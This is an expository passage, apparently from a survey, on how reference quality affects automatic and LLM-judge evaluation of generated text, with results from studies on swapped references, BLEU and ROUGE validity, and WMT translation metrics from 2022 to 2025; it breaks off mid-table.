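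A reference can also be bad enough to harm an evaluation without resembling any one system's output. The Chinese–English reference at WMT 2023 had more serious errors than the output of most of the systems it was used to evaluate, a much larger fault than any that Hamon and Mostefa corrected.

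## References given to language models that act as judges

BLEU scores a text only by comparing it with the reference, so errors in the reference affect the score. An LLM judge can also use what it learned in training, and the source if the prompt includes it. The reference is part of the judge's prompt, usually with an instruction on how to use it.

For short factual answers, many researchers use OpenAI's SimpleQA template. The judge sees a question, a reference answer labelled "gold target" and the answer to grade, and replies with a letter that means correct, incorrect or not attempted. For translation, a common prompt contains the source, the reference and the output, and the judge scores the output from 0 to 100 "with respect to the human reference".

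A language model judge can follow a wrong reference, as BLEU does, or ignore a reference that conflicts with its own beliefs and grade by those beliefs instead. Ignoring the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, but it could help when the reference is wrong.

### Swapped answers to factual questions

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately created such conflicts by replacing each reference answer with a wrong one. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (both general knowledge) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a random swap, the new answer was one of the same type from another question. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, for example, Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer, replaced Gianluigi Buffon. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied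 a believable wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann, and the team kept it only if none of the judges rated it correct.

GPT-4o wrote one full-sentence answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference. Each judge graded both answers against both references. Lee and colleagues counted verdicts as accurate if the judge accepted the answer that matched the reference in the prompt and rejected the other, regardless of which answer was true.

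They tested 13 judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. With the original references, most were over 90% accurate. These are some of the results after random swaps:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy, NQ-Open (points) | Fall in accuracy, SciQ (points) | True answers marked wrong, NQ-Open | False answers that match the reference marked right, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 91.7% | 26.8% |
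| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 74.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 64.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 83.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 92.6% | 98.7% |

Lee and colleagues count high values in the last two columns as successes because they want a judge to follow the reference it is given. That is reasonable if the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. But if the reference is wrong, these columns show how often the error affects the score. GPT-5 is then among the worst judges in the table, because nearly every mistake in the reference carries over into its scores.

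Ignoring the reference doesn't help accurate systems much either. GPT-4o usually gave the false answer no credit, but it also marked the true answer wrong 92% of the time, so neither system earned a point on most questions. A few judges did accept the true answer when it contradicted the reference. On SciQ, for example, Qwen-2.5-72B marked it wrong only 23% of the time.

Judges followed a wrong reference much more often when the swapped-in answer was plausible. Accuracy on NQ-Open, scored against the swapped reference, fell by 13 points for GPT-4o and by only 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, which rejected 87% of the true answers and accepted 98% of the false answers that matched the reference. Human writers' mistakes are probably more like the plausible swaps, so benchmark builders should worry more about judges that follow wrong references than about judges that ignore them.

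Several results suggest that judges ignore a reference because it conflicts with their beliefs. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference, accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell more when the false answer was a famous person than an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o, prompted to explain its reasoning, wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan. It then marked the answer "Bing Russell" as incorrect. The template has no option for reporting a bad reference, so a benchmark that keeps only the final letter loses this observation.

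### What made judges follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. Telling the model to rely only on the gold target, even when it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, cut the fall on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points for random swaps and from 13.0 to 11.2 for plausible ones. Adding worked examples with swapped references had little effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first reduced the fall for plausible swaps on all four question sets, in one case from 8.4 to 2.1 points. But it increased the fall for random swaps on three of the four, including SciQ, where it went from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

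Models trained to reason at length did consistently better, but larger models did not. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B fell about a quarter as far as the ordinary version, and GPT-5 never fell by more than 2.8 points on any question set. Lee and colleagues also suggest training judges on examples of conflict, but they did not test this.

With ordinary references, conflicts seem to be much rarer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which graded short answers against a reference. In the only error, the judge ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the answer correctly explained that the two characters have no names. The judge understandably accepted this, although the reference belonged to a different reading of the question.

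### The judge's own answer as the reference

A team without reference answers can have the judge answer the question first and then use that answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges, which graded answers from three weaker models. In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and bakes 5 in a pie. The judge works out that 17 are left, and its answer goes into the grading prompt beside the other model's answer, 11.

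Without a reference, the judges were too lenient. Across three of the datasets, they marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were. A reference of their own helped with this when it was right. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the judges' F1 scores for grading wrong answers rose from between 0.46 and 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.97. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.)

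Grading got worse when the judge's own answer, which it used as the reference, was wrong. A judge that had calculated 11 apples would reject a correct answer of 17. It would be unlikely to detect the error, because the reference matches its own answer. On MMLU Pro, the method beat plain judging only for models that got more than half the questions right, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. They recommend the method only for judges that are good at the task.

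One advantage of using the judge's own answer as the reference is that a model's accuracy on the questions becomes a fair guide to how well it will grade, which makes it easier to choose a judge. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a model could answer a question and whether it graded other answers to that question correctly, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. With plain judging, the correlation never exceeded 0.5 in 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With the judge's own answer as the reference, it exceeded 0.5 in 22 of them.

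### Translation judges that neglect the source

A translation judge can, in principle, check the reference against the source. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges use the source by varying what the prompt contained. They asked for scores from 0 to 100 on the WMT 2022 outputs with MQM ratings. The table shows GPT-3.5's results, and its last column covers only the 343 Chinese passages whose reference had an MQM penalty of two points or more.

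| The judge sees the output and | System pairs ordered correctly | Segment-level tau, English–German | Segment-level tau, Chinese–English | Segment-level tau, Chinese–English, poor references only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 75.9% | 0.181 | 0.228 | 0.196 |
| the source | 87.6% | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.142 |
| the reference | 89.1% | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.169 |
| both | 87.6% | 0.255 | 0.274 | 0.187 |

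The judge did best with the reference alone, and adding the source made it slightly worse. The largest Llama 2 model showed the same pattern. Comparing two texts in the same language is presumably easier than comparing texts in two languages. Training a small Llama 2 model on human error annotations improved its scores, but it still agreed best with people at segment level when given only the reference. Gain and colleagues found that COMET also relies heavily on the reference.

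A judge that sees only the reference can't tell when the reference has dropped or changed a fact. Huang and colleagues therefore tested passages with poor references, and agreement with people fell from 0.286 to 0.169 when the judge saw the reference. Agreement also fell from 0.220 to 0.142 when the judge saw only the source, so these passages are probably harder to judge whatever the reference. The gap between the two conditions, a fairer measure of how much the reference helped, shrank from 0.066 to 0.027. On these passages, GPT-3.5 agreed best with people when it saw neither, perhaps because it was then judging fluency, which tends to go with accuracy.

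These models date from 2023 and are much weaker than the LLM judges in the 2025 shared task, so newer judges may not neglect the source as these did. A judge given only the reference cannot check it against the source, however good the model is.

### Longer responses

References can also help judges compare longer responses that have no single correct answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 11 openly available models picked the better of two responses to an instruction. The researchers compared these choices with human choices on five datasets, including one of summaries. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references.

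The gain from adding a reference depended on the judge's instructions. An earlier prompt that included a reference but little guidance matched people's choices 74.0% of the time, barely more than the 73.7% for Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference. Their RefEval prompt, which uses the same references but instructs the judge to check facts against them and compare how closely each response matches their quality, reached 79.1%. With RefMatch, where the judge is asked only which response is more similar to the reference, the figure was 77.7%.

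Weak judges gained the most: with RefEval, Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from access to a stronger model's knowledge. But the strongest judges also improved on a set of deliberately tricky examples when people had edited the references.

RefEval would probably be unreliable when references contain semantic noise. The prompt describes the reference as "effective and factually correct" and instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond it. If the Cotto reference leaves out the price, a judge that follows this instruction would mark down the output that correctly includes "cheap", much as BLEU does. Shi and colleagues did not test the prompt with deliberately faulty references.

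They did vary reference quality when they used the judge for training. A small Llama model first learned to imitate reference responses written by DeepSeek-V3. It then judged pairs of its own responses with RefEval and trained on the resulting preferences. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, it scored 73.1, against 67.5 when it judged without references and 56.4 when ROUGE replaced the judge. With weaker references by GPT-4o-mini, the model did worse overall, and the gain over judging without references shrank from 5.6 points to 1.8. On a second test, Arena-Hard, the gain grew from 4.9 points to 16.6, so the effect of reference quality is unclear. LLM judges scored both tests, so some of the gains may reflect a style that such judges score highly.

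### Reports, surveys and summaries

Long documents show most clearly why results for short answers may not carry over. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the judges' verdicts with those of experts. These are averages over seven of their judges, which range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1:

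| What the judge assesses | Agreement without a reference | Agreement with a reference | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer of a long piece of reasoning | 54% | 81% | 7 of 7 |
| Research reports, existing Chinese set | 53% | 62% | 6 of 7 |
| Research reports, new Chinese and English set | 41% | 42% | 4 of 7 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 53% | 62% | 6 of 7 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 56% | 54% | 3 of 7 |
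| Insight in medical reviews | 51% | 49% | 3 of 7 |

The outputs in the first row are long, but the judge only has to check the final answer, so the reference works as it does for a short question. A survey or medical review can be good in many ways, and a reference shows only one of them. References helped judges assess a survey's organisation but not its content.

Even a correct reference can make a judge less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether judges could find the errors that people had marked in generated texts. For news summaries, giving judges the article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. Judges given the output and the reference, without the article, did no better than judges given only the output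 (balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565, where 0.5 is chance). For questions with a single answer, a reference helped.

The likely reason is that the judge treats differences from the reference as errors. A summary may include a fact that the article supports but the reference leaves out. A judge with access to the article can check such facts directly, and on this evidence a reference summary mostly hinders the judging.

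## How well reference-based scores have agreed with human judgement in generation tasks

The most common test of a metric keeps the existing references and measures how well the metric's scores correlate with human ratings of the same outputs. Outside translation, most of these correlations are weak. Such studies take less work than replacing the references, but they make it harder to tell why the scores and ratings disagree.

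### Weather forecasts

Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, tested five metrics on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. One forecast reads "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN FALLING VARIABLE 4-8 BY LATE EVENING", with speeds in knots. Reiter and Belz compared human forecasts with texts from six generators. SumTime, a program built on hand-written rules, and a simple template method both selected what to report from numerical weather data. The other four took their content from a human forecast and generated only the wording.

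In the main experiment, 14 experienced forecast readers rated texts for 14 different days, giving separate marks for clarity and accuracy. Three meteorologists wrote references from the raw data. These are the correlations between each metric's scores and the average ratings:

| Metric | Clarity, all seven sources | Accuracy, all seven sources | Clarity, the five sources with the same content |
|---|---|---|---|
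| NIST | 0.70 | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | −0.28 | 0.86 |
| String-edit similarity | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.43 | −0.31 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.55 |

The metrics tracked clarity to some extent but did not track accuracy. The negative figures come from SumTime and the template method, the two generators that chose their own content. Readers rated these two the most accurate of the seven sources, but BLEU ranked them fifth and last. Among the other five sources, which shared their content, BLEU's correlation with accuracy was 0.50.

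For one October day, the three meteorologists who wrote the references gave the first wind speed as 12–17, 12–15 and 12–16 knots, gave three different ranges of direction, and disagreed about how far the wind would drop by night. An accurate forecast that summarised the same data in a fourth way would match none of them well. Readers also rated SumTime's forecasts as significantly more accurate than those that professionals had written for actual use, so similarity to human writing was a doubtful standard.

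In an earlier experiment, Reiter and Belz had meteorologists rewrite the original human forecasts to keep the content constant, and used the results as references. Because the references were based on the original forecasts, every metric ranked those forecasts first, although the expert readers ranked them third of six. Excluding the original forecasts raised NIST's correlation with the experts' judgements from 0.53 to 0.84. The post-edited Czech reference at WMT 2020 favoured Online-B for the same reason.

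Seven averages are very few for estimating a correlation. By the usual approximation, a measured 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.95, and a measured −0.12 with one from about −0.8 to 0.7. Reiter and Belz acknowledge that none of their correlations would be significant under a strict test. They recommend using metrics cautiously to supplement human ratings of language quality, but not to judge content. They also doubt that the results apply to longer and more varied texts.

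That advice leaves out accuracy, which readers care about most. In an earlier evaluation of SumTime, when readers found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate, they preferred the more accurate one overall in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%.

### Restaurants and hotels

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) looked at single sentences in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*. They took 2,460 outputs from three trained generators on three small datasets about restaurants and hotels, and had three crowd workers rate each one from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. They also calculated 21 metrics, some of which used no reference.

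No metric reached even a moderate correlation with human judgement. The best reference-based result was 0.30, between single-word BLEU and informativeness, for one system on one dataset. For other combinations of system and dataset, the best reference-based correlation with informativeness was as low as 0.09, no higher than the best correlation obtained with random numbers. The highest correlation for any metric, 0.33, was for the number of words per sentence.

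Word-overlap metrics can give a low score to text that people rate highly. Given the input that a hotel called the Donatello has internet, one system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". Raters gave this output 6 out of 6, but the average of the word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, was 1.4. The closest reference was "the donatello has internet".

The metrics agreed better with human ratings on bad outputs. Correlations ran from 0.3 to 0.5 among outputs that people rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 among average and good ones. At most 7% of outputs got low ratings, and 79% scored 5 or 6 for informativeness, so the metrics were weakest on most of the data. A developer could still use such a metric to find a system's failures.

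Novikova and colleagues also conclude that metrics are reliable at system level, but they compared only two systems on each dataset. The system with more word overlap had the higher average human rating for informativeness on all three datasets, which would happen by chance one time in eight. It had the higher average for naturalness on two datasets and for quality on one.

*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared metric scores with human ratings for nine systems from the WebNLG contest, each tested on 223 inputs with about three references per input. At system level, the only significant correlation was between METEOR and semantic adequacy. At sentence level, every correlation was significant. METEOR's correlation with adequacy was 0.73, and the others were between 0.49 and 0.59. The difference in significance means little, because the system-level analysis had nine data points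 and the sentence-level analysis had about 2,000.

These sentence-level figures are much higher than those for the restaurants and hotels, probably in part because the two teams grouped their data differently. Shimorina pooled the outputs of all nine systems, so differences between good and bad systems raise the correlation. Novikova and colleagues calculated it separately for each system, so it reflects only how well the metrics rank sentences from the same system, which is harder.

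### Reiter's review of BLEU

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter searched the titles in the main archive of language-processing papers and kept only studies with at least five systems, or five texts for text-level correlations. Reiter classed correlations of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low or negative. These thresholds come from medicine, where researchers use them to judge whether an easily measured outcome such as viral load can substitute for survival.

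Correlations with human judgement were mostly medium or high only for machine translation at the system level. They were poor for single translated texts, and for data-to-text and similar generation tasks at both the system and text level. Reiter concluded that BLEU is suitable for quick checks while developing a translation system. The evidence did not support using it for other tasks, for single texts, or as the main proof that a new method works.

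Correlations vary widely even in the favourable group. For news translation between English and German at WMT, Reiter lists 20 system-level correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 2007 to 2016. They range from −0.43 to 0.90, and only six reach 0.70, all from 2013 or later. A researcher could not have predicted BLEU's correlation in one year from its correlation the year before.

The human evaluations in the review were also limited, because they all took place in artificial settings, mostly with paid raters. Only one paper compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all the correlations it found were low or negative.

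Reiter offered some explanations for the gap between translation and other tasks in a 2018 blog post, *Why doesnt BLEU work for NLG?*, and called them speculation. Generation systems often aim to write as well as people or better, and a metric that rewards closeness to a human text cannot recognise a better one. Readers also like varied wording, which lowers BLEU, and the same data can be expressed in many ways. Reiter could not say why this should matter less in translation, but a commenter suggested that a source sentence usually fixes details such as tense and number, while a structured input may leave them open. Another possibility is that translation researchers had for years published the methods that scored well on BLEU and dropped the rest.

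### Summaries that people preferred and metrics marked down

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that metric scores directly conflicted with human judgements. They compared GPT-3, which received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences, with two systems trained on reference summaries. BRIO was fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, and T0 was trained on many tasks, including news summarisation. For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles, three people picked the best and worst summaries.

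| System | CNN: chosen best | CNN: chosen worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: chosen best | BBC: chosen worst | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranks the three systems in the reverse order of how often people chose them as best. BRIO also scored higher than GPT-3 on all the other reference-based metrics, including BERTScore, on each of the three datasets where the team could run BRIO. PEGASUS, another fine-tuned system, beat GPT-3 on nearly all of these metrics. T0 usually did too, except on Newsroom, the only one of the four datasets not in its training data.

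The comparison is imperfect because people judged summaries of articles from 2022, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training, while the metrics scored summaries of older test articles. People also disagreed with each other, and the three judges unanimously chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles. But BRIO, a fine-tuned system, was not obviously disadvantaged. About 30% of its summaries of BBC articles were obviously broken, and Goyal and colleagues replaced these with better ones where they could.

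The team also tried seven reference-free metrics, and none of them ranked the systems as people did on both kinds of news either. Some of these metrics were trained on reference summaries from the same datasets, so a reference can bias a score even when the metric doesn't use it at test time.

Agreement with human judgement has not recovered with later models. *References Matter* found correlations close to zero for summaries by Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. It also found that the best metric depends on what people rate. For older systems' news summaries, BERTScore agreed best with ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance, while METEOR and averaged ROUGE did better on consistency with the article.

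### How much research still relies on BLEU and ROUGE

The old metrics are still widely used despite all this. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. These shares slightly understate usage, because they include papers that ran no experiments. About two thirds of the uses of LLM judges involved no reference.

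Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed how papers use metrics and found inappropriate choices of metric, missing implementation details and no reported correlation with human judgement. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, reviewed 20 years of criticism and observed that few researchers adopt better methods. Reiter (2025), in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, judged that evaluation had improved a lot over the decade but was still not good enough.

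Because studies like these had found metrics unreliable, Dušek and colleagues, who organised the E2E contest, had crowd workers compare its 20 main systems. To keep this affordable, they used TrueSkill, an algorithm that builds a full ranking from direct comparisons between a few systems at a time.

### Why a correlation may be weak

A reference-based score depends on both the references and the formula that compares them with the output. *ARGENT* (Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal score as the output's similarity to the closest of all possible correct texts. A real score can fall short of this ideal because the closest text is not among the references or because the formula measures similarity badly. The score's correlation with human ratings also depends on the ratings themselves and on which systems are tested. A correlation study measures the combined effect of these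 factors, so separating their effects requires changing one factor and holding the rest fixed.

If noisy references lower the correlation, correcting them should raise it. The cleanest test would fix only the factual errors in each reference, leaving its other wording and length alone, and keep the same outputs, ratings and metric. A control set with similar rewording but the errors left in would show whether the correction or the new wording made the difference. The XSum study by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, in which new references turned a negative correlation positive, comes close, but it also changed the length and number of the references. *References Matter* offers suggestive evidence from CNN/DailyMail. When its researchers used n-gram metrics to score summaries against ten newly written ones, the original reference scored lower than almost every system's output.

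To test whether there are too few references, researchers can collect many of equal quality for the same inputs and recalculate the correlation between metric scores and human judgement with one reference, then two, then three. *References Matter* did this, and the correlation rose for older systems but not for language models. Comparing datasets is a poor substitute because they differ in more than the number of references. Novikova and colleagues found that metrics agreed best with people on the dataset with two references per input, not on those with more than five, and suggested that with many references almost any output will match one of them. But the dataset with two references also had shorter references and none of the simple messages, such as confirmations and goodbyes, for which the metrics agreed less well with people.

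If a metric agrees poorly with human judgement even when the reference is ideal, the metric itself is probably at fault, perhaps because it penalizes a missing comma as much as a wrong price. Researchers can approximate an ideal reference by having a person correct each output with as few changes as possible. Translation researchers have found that edit counts against these corrected texts agree better with human judgement than edit counts against references written in advance. It takes less work to compare several metrics on the same outputs, references and ratings, as the annual WMT metrics contests do for translation. This comparison shows which metric is better, but not how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the references.

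Noisy human ratings limit how high any correlation with them can go. This limit can be measured by having a second group of people rate the same outputs independently. In Novikova and colleagues' study, agreement among the raters was 0.45 out of a possible 1. Even if 0.45 is the reliability of the combined rating, correcting for rater noise with the attenuation formula would raise the best reference-based correlation only from 0.30 to about 0.45. If 0.45 is the reliability of a single rater, the correction would raise it only to about 0.36. Rater noise therefore explains at most part of the weak correlation, although reliability may be lower within one system's outputs, which vary less in quality.

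Rater noise can also be systematic. In the first weather experiment, one expert gave an average score of 4.17, compared with 3.06 overall, and happened to rate four texts from one generator but only one from another. Reiter and Belz avoided this in the second experiment by having each person rate the same number of texts from every generator.

The last explanation is that the systems are too close in quality for any metric to tell apart. Researchers can test this by adding versions of the outputs that are worse by a known amount, for example by deleting one fact from a tenth, a quarter and half of one system's texts. If the metric orders these versions correctly but not the original systems, the original differences may be too small. Researchers then need more test inputs and ratings to establish whether one system is better. Small differences cannot explain the GPT-3 result, because people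 had clear preferences there and the metrics strongly favoured the systems people liked less.

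## Translation shared tasks from 2022 to 2026

Most correlation studies assume the reference is good, but WMT's raters often score it alongside the machine translations, as they did with the poor Chinese–English reference of 2023. The shared tasks since 2022 therefore show how good professional references are, and how well metrics work with a good reference, a bad one or none.

### How the references ranked

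The team behind *REBEAL* went through the MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024 and looked up where each human reference stood among the systems it was meant to judge:

| Year | Languages | Rank of the reference | Segments with at least one marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
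| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

Where the table gives two ranks, the raters scored two references. A reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024.

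It seems more likely that the systems improved than that the references got worse. The Spanish reference had errors in fewer segments than any other in the table but still came eighth, while the Hebrew–English one had errors in 30% of its segments and came first. However, three language pairs are not many, and WMT changes its raters, guidelines and texts from year to year.

The percentages in the last column are hard to compare. Each English–Chinese segment in 2022 had three annotations, which gave more chances to find an error. The English–German segments in 2023 are whole paragraphs, so a single error affects more text. *REBEAL* reports a median share of 31.8%, but the median of the nine figures is 40.5%.

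Some of the errors are serious. Wrong names made up 2.6%, 7.4% and 14.7% of all marked errors in the references of the three sets where annotators recorded them separately, and the annotators rated at least 19% of them as major.

The 2024 result was different under another protocol. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) used ESA ratings in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and the human reference was in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. The top group contains all the translations whose scores are too close to separate statistically, so a reference can belong to it without having the highest average. Kocmi and colleagues also knew that the English–Hindi reference was below standard. On this evidence, a professional reference in 2024 was usually about as good as the best systems' translations, but no longer clearly better.

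Even in 2023, the references scored only slightly better than the machine translations. In the Hebrew–English task, the reference had 1.17 penalty points per segment, and GPT-4, prompted with five examples, had 1.33. The German reference had 2.96 points overall and GPT-4 had 3.72, but on the news passages alone the online service Online-W did better than the reference, with 2.69 points to 3.12.

### What a bad reference did in 2023

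Freitag and colleagues, who ran the WMT 2023 metrics shared task, note that when a human translation ranks below machine output, that usually means something is wrong with the ratings, so they rechecked the Chinese–English annotations before accepting them. The reference did badly on all three types of text. It ranked 11th on user reviews, 13th on news and last of the 16 translations on product manuals, where it had 5.17 penalty points per segment and the next worst had 3.39. The manuals made up only 123 of the 1,177 annotated segments, so they can't account for the overall result.

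Freitag and colleagues report that the poor reference significantly lowered all the metrics' agreement with the raters, though this can only apply to metrics that use the reference. The teams that submitted sets of deliberately tricky examples that year also concluded that reference quality matters.

The contest's final scores show how little a reference added to the strongest metrics. Each score is a weighted average of ten measures of agreement over the three language pairs:

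| Metric | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET (several models combined) | 0.825 | 0.808 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| COMET and CometKiwi (2022 versions) | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| Prism, not trained on ratings | 0.744 | 0.455 |
| BLEU | 0.696 | – |
| chrF | 0.694 | – |

The three metrics trained on human ratings gained less than 0.02 from having a reference, and CometKiwi, which doesn't use one, did slightly better than COMET. One of the three language pairs had the bad reference, so these figures probably understate how much a good reference helps. Prism did far worse without a reference. Metrics not trained on human ratings seem to need a reference much more, perhaps because trained metrics have learned from thousands of rated translations what a good translation looks like.

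Freitag and colleagues also tried to fix the problem afterwards by building a synthetic reference from the competing systems' outputs, using the human MQM ratings those outputs had already received. With 15 systems translating each segment, at least one probably translated it correctly, and the ratings can be used to identify which one.

This is a cheap way to repair a test set that other researchers will reuse. It can't help the shared task it comes from, because people must rate the systems first, and those ratings already rank them. The resulting reference also favours the systems whose wording it contains, as the post-edited Czech reference did in 2020.

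### Metrics with and without references in 2025

The subtitle of the WMT 2025 findings by Lavie and colleagues includes the phrase "References Still Help". The shared task covered 16 language pairs, and professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of them. The system-level measure for those 14 pairs is soft pairwise accuracy, on which guessing would score about 0.5. The segment-level measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the metric orders as the rater did, including ties.

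| Metric | Reference? | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.666 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.633 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.602 |
| COMET (2022) | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
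| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |

TASER prompts o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. YiSi-1 compares words by their vectors, as BERTScore does, and gives rarer words more weight.

All three metrics that come in two versions did better with the reference, but the TASER pair is weaker evidence that references help. Its developers also submitted scores from the reference version for English–Italian and English–Maasai, the two language pairs that had no references. There it averaged 0.633, against 0.601 for the version designed to work without references. That gap of 0.032 is the same as on the 14 pairs that did have references, so something other than the reference, such as the prompt, must separate the two versions. The gap was somewhat larger with references only at segment level (0.050 against 0.035).

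Comparing COMET with CometKiwi doesn't isolate the effect of references either, because their developers built them on different language models. CometKiwi did especially badly at system level. Its score of 0.526 was barely better than chance at picking the better of two systems, and only slightly above the 0.509 of a control metric that uses only the source text.

GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level score of the roughly 45 metrics in the ranking, using only the source and the output, but at segment level it fell behind BLEU. Part of the reason may be that a language model prompted for a score from 0 to 100 tends to give round numbers, so many translations of the same passage get the same score. The control metric that uses only the source gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it agrees with the raters only where they gave a tie, and it scored 0.193. Llama 4 Maverick, another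 of the prompted models, scored 0.176, as one would expect from a metric that produces ties nearly all the time. Ties do much less harm at system level because averaging over hundreds of passages brings small differences back.

### Why chrF beat the trained metrics

The strangest result was at segment level, where the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. Two years earlier, chrF had been far behind every recent trained metric. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest some causes, but say it needs further analysis.

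WMT had changed the test by picking source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate, using longer and therefore fewer passages, and adding languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. As a result, translation quality varied more. Using fewer passages makes all the results noisier but shouldn't favour one type of metric. The new languages are a better explanation, since few or no rated translations into them were available to train metrics, and chrF needs no training. The wider range of quality would also help chrF, because even a crude metric can separate good translations from broken ones.

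The way WMT chose passages for rating may also have mattered, though Lavie and colleagues don't list it among the causes. To avoid paying people to read near-identical translations, the organisers had them rate only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This left out the passages where chrF had the fewest differences to score.

Lavie and colleagues tested whether their choice of measure explained their results by replacing soft pairwise accuracy with plain pairwise accuracy. The scores barely changed, with chrF falling from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET from 0.709 to 0.701.

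Another explanation is that some teams had optimised their translation systems for the trained metrics. A team can have its system write many translations of a passage, score them all with a reference-free metric and submit the best, which is known as re-ranking. It can also use Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which picks the translation that a metric rates as most similar to all the others. The submitted text then scores higher on that metric, and on related ones, than its quality warrants. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), in which the contest organisers ranked systems by metrics alone, warns that the ranking may favour systems that use these techniques.

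Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level scores on a selection of systems, to allow for those that had optimised for metrics:

| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
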